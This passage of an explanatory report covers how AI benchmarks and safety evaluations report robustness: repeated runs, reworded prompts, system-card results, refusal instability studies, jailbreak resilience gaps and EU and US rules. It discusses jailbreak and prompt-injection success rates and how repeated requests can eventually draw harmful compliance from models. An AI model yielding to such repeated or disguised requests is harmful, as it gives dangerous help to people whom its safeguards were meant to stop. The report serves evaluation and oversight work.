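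The analysis also limits what readers can conclude from the Princeton study, which used one scaffold for each benchmark. Its scores describe 15 models in those scaffolds, and a model that did poorly on paraphrases in one scaffold might do well in another. Hardy and colleagues studied success rates, so nobody yet knows whether rankings by consistency or prompt robustness depend on the scaffold to the same degree. The repeated runs and paraphrases alone in the Princeton protocol require 1,910 attempts per model, so testing three scaffolds would require 5,730.

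## Who reports robustness in practice, and what do safety tests and regulations ask for?

NVIDIA's SCORE leaderboard and Princeton's agent tracker publish robustness figures for models that other companies built. Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Recent cards include results from repeated runs for many tests but much less information about rewording. European law requires some AI systems to be robust without specifying how to measure robustness, and American guidance is voluntary.

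### What system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It averages most capability results over five trials and usually names the scaffold. Some tests have more trials, such as 16 per problem on a physics benchmark. The main results table has no error bars, but some of the detailed results do. On a legal benchmark, for example, Fable 5.1 met every marking criterion on 19.1% of tasks, plus or minus 0.9 points over five runs.

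The error bars measure different things on different benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, every model has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The usual formula gives the same figures if each trial is counted as a separate task. For example, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of 660 trials, and √(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) is 1.9 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of trials, the standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that a given model solves two thirds of the science tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks presumably differ in difficulty too. If so, its error bars include random variation between runs but understate how much the scores would change with a different set of tasks.

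For Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and research tasks, the card also gives pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three trials. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% | 18 |
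| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 20 |

Fable 5.1 has the second-lowest average but ties for the highest pass^3, because its results changed between trials on only nine tasks. A buyer who needs the same task done correctly every time would do no worse with it than with Opus 5, at least on this test. However, the comparison is uneven because only Fable 5.1 ran with its safeguards on, and they ended four of its 324 trials, which count as failures.

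Safeguards complicate other comparisons too. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, five points below Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model. That gap is larger than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 blocked a prompt, outside testers could either count the refusal as a failure or let an older model answer. The second option measures the product more than the model.

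The scaffold can matter more than the difference between two model generations. On OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text and measured 67.1% for Mythos 5 and 69.0% for Fable 5.1. Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the documents as images and measured 57.9%.

The card gives no scores under reworded instructions for its coding, search and computer-use benchmarks. One result suggests that such scores would be informative. On FrontierCode, a test of software changes, Fable 5.1 did worse at high reasoning settings than at medium ones because it made small edits that nobody had requested. Anthropic found that adding an instruction to be brief reduced these edits. It used the official prompt for the published score, which is the right choice for comparing models. But it does not report the score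 with the added instruction, which developers who write their own prompts would also want.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It warns that results from its tests on difficult user conversations are "subject to some variation", but its description of these tests doesn't give the amount of variation or the number of runs behind each score. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because the original test had been misconfigured, an error that extra runs would have repeated.

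Even a card that states the number of runs can mislead a reader who misses how the developer combined them. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (February 2026) averages eight runs on chemistry olympiad problems. On a physics benchmark, it reports pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so the two results are not comparable.

### What evaluation software supports

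Developers rarely need new software to report robustness better. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, can run each item any number of times, or "epochs", though the default is one. The evaluator can average the results, count an item as solved if at least one run succeeds, or require at least k successes. Requiring five successes in five epochs gives the share of items the model solved every time.

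Inspect can also calculate standard errors for groups of related items, so that evaluators don't count ten paraphrases of one question as ten questions. The evaluator still has to write the paraphrases, check their meaning and label which original each belongs to. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source tool from the research group EleutherAI, also supports repeats and standard errors. HELM goes further on wording by including mild edits to test items in its software. Repeating a test therefore only requires changing a setting, but rewording it still takes research, which may be one reason system cards report repeated runs much more than reworded tests.

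### Why one run is weak evidence of safety

Rare results matter most in a safety test because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of showing a refusal, but someone who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The same arithmetic applies to very good scores. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall from 98% to 19%, a large improvement that still leaves a real risk. OpenAI's measure for multi-turn jailbreaks accounts for repeated attempts. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which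 is worst-case accuracy with attacks as the variants.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change without any attack. The study sent each of 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got responses with different labels.

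Larsen then asked how often a small number of runs of Llama 3.1 8B would give the same label as the majority of all runs. That majority comes from 20 runs when temperatures are mixed and from five runs at each single temperature.

| Runs per request | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Temperatures mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

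The study's best-known figure is 92.5%, but its single-temperature columns are more useful because few evaluators mix temperatures. Those columns slightly overstate how well a single run matches the reference, because that run is one of the five that make up the reference. One run at temperature zero is reliable evidence about behavior at that temperature, but weaker evidence about a product that runs at a higher one.

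For dangerous requests, evaluators should report how often the model complies with each request rather than how often its runs agree with the majority, because the majority label hides occasional compliance. Suppose a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20 and complies three times. One run matches the majority 85% of the time, and averaging more runs makes "refuse" look more certain. Yet at a 15% compliance rate, a user who tries ten times has an 80% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

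Larsen counts compliance separately. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once, and the median expected number of attempts needed for these combinations was two. Some of them involve requests the model usually answers, so the median does not show that a model that normally refuses a request will comply on the second try. In the other 87% of combinations, the model never fully complied in 20 runs, which only rules out full-compliance rates above roughly 14%, with 95% confidence.

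The results varied greatly with the kind of request. Of the 112 requests the study classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, and the compliance rate was 46%. Based on the published rates, these requests seem to account for almost all the cases where Llama fully complied. Requests about self-harm were very stable. The study is good evidence that small models respond inconsistently where the rules are unclear, but much weaker evidence that they do so for the most dangerous requests.

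Part of the instability came from the labelling. Llama's share of requests with mixed labels was 32% under one judge and 27% under another. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text five times at temperature zero, but the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those requests. Treating partial help as refusal cut the average share of requests with mixed labels from 25% to 11%. The study did not test much larger models, so it is an open question whether they are as unstable.

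Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows an idea from electronics testing, where engineers run components hot to make faults appear sooner. The two-phase test sends the same prompt many times under conditions such as a higher sampling temperature, treats each response as an independent trial, and estimates the chance that a given response fails.

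1. A calibration phase uses one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, at temperatures up to 1.0, to find how many repeats are needed before failures show up reliably.
2. A comparison phase gives several models about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. It first imitates a normal benchmark, with three responses per prompt at temperature zero, and then samples the same prompts more deeply at 0, 0.5 and 0.8.

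The normal benchmark in this design collects only about 270 responses, and at temperature zero many are likely to be identical. Broadwater found that models with similar scores on this shallow test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.

The deeper test also used higher temperatures, though, so a fair comparison of three runs with many would use only temperature zero. A failure here is any response that the judge does not label both safe and coherent, so harmless gibberish counts. Producing gibberish at temperature 0.8 makes a model unreliable, but that is a different problem from giving dangerous help. The failure rate also applies only to requests like those in the test, which most users never send. A rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures per million such requests.

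### AILuminate's resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, reports safety with and without attack. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a model requests from several categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the share of responses that are safe. The jailbreak version also disguises requests using known types of attack. The "resilience gap" is the difference:

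resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

In the draft version 0.5, published in October 2025, the average gap was about 20 percentage points for text models and about 25 for models that accept images with text. These early results are not a reliable guide to how late-2026 models perform, because they come from a draft and both attacks and defences have changed since.

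Unlike a single safety score, a published gap shows how much of a model's good behaviour depends on users not attacking it. But the gap, like the performance drop rate, means little without the scores used to calculate it, and it also depends on how strong the attacks are.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the article covers a language model in a recruitment tool but not most chatbots. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people. These seem to include a job applicant's unusual phrasing.

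Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The requirement to report robustness comes from Article 13, under which the instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Neither article requires testing with paraphrases or sets a number of runs or an acceptable loss of accuracy.

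The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates that apply.

A main reason for the proposal was that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for European standards under the Act. Once the Commission has accepted one of these standards, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Without an accepted standard on robustness, each provider has to choose a measure and defend it, so the providers of two recruitment tools could report figures that nobody can compare.

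Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to test them adversarially. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy the Code and California's frontier AI law, among other rules.

In the United States, NIST's guidance on the subject is voluntary. Its main document, AI 800-2, is a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluation that appeared in January 2026 and that the Princeton researchers commented on. It covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results, including their statistical uncertainty. NIST's February report on statistical models adds methods for estimating that uncertainty.

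| Document | Who it concerns | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate robustness, with the tested level in the instructions | Binding from the date that applies to the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Standardised evaluation and adversarial testing | Binding since August 2025 |
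| EU Code of Practice | The same developers | Methods for meeting those duties | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Anyone who runs benchmarks | A clear purpose, a documented set-up and a statement of uncertainty | Voluntary |

### Should robustness reporting be compulsory?

The first argument for requiring developers to report robustness is that they choose which prompts to report results for. Mizrahi, Lior and their colleagues showed that the choice of prompt can change which model ranks first, and readers of a system card cannot see the prompts that the developer tried and dropped. Outsiders can repeat some tests, but safeguards, private scaffolds and the cost of running long tasks make this harder than it was for the small open models in most robustness studies.

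A developer that has already run every task five times can also publish the share of tasks solved all five times, without another run. Anthropic does this for Toolathlon, and the table above shows that this figure changes the comparison.

Most of the expense comes from rewording. FrontierSWE, one of the benchmarks in Anthropic's card, has 34 engineering tasks, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each. Running five trials of each task can take up to 3,400 hours of agent time per model. Running five trials on each of five wordings could take up to 17,000 hours, and 34 tasks might still be too few to detect the effect of rewording. The same design takes little compute on a multiple-choice test. A rule that required one procedure for every benchmark would waste money on the long tasks, and this would be hardest on small companies.

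A harder objection to answer is that developers can game a requirement. If a regulator names the perturbations, developers can train on them, and scores will rise even if users' own phrasing still causes errors. Some measures also reward useless or unsafe behaviour. A model that refuses everything has a resilience gap of zero, and a model that complies with every harmful request gets a perfect score on Larsen's stability index, the share of responses that carry the most common label. A requirement would have to pair each of these measures with a second figure, such as accuracy or the rate of safe responses.

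Keeping test questions secret reduces the opportunity to train on the answers. OpenAI used an attacking model that it had kept out of training to write half of its fixed jailbreak prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a stricter arrangement in August, in which outside bodies, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, test one of its smaller Gemini models on confidential questions inside a cryptographically sealed environment. However, outsiders cannot check secret questions for faulty paraphrases. In the recreated *GSM-Symbolic* test, most of the apparent fragility disappeared after a review of the added remarks, which would have been impossible without access to them. Giving trusted auditors access to secret questions would partly solve this problem.

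A legal minimum score looks premature, since researchers still disagree about what to measure and a sound model could fail because the test variants were faulty. The case for compulsory disclosure is much stronger. Developers could report the number of runs, the exact prompts, the scaffold, how refusals were treated and the results for each item, since they already need all of this to calculate a headline score. Tests with checked rewordings could then be compulsory for uses where the public supplies the wording and a wrong answer does serious harm, such as screening claims at a benefits office.
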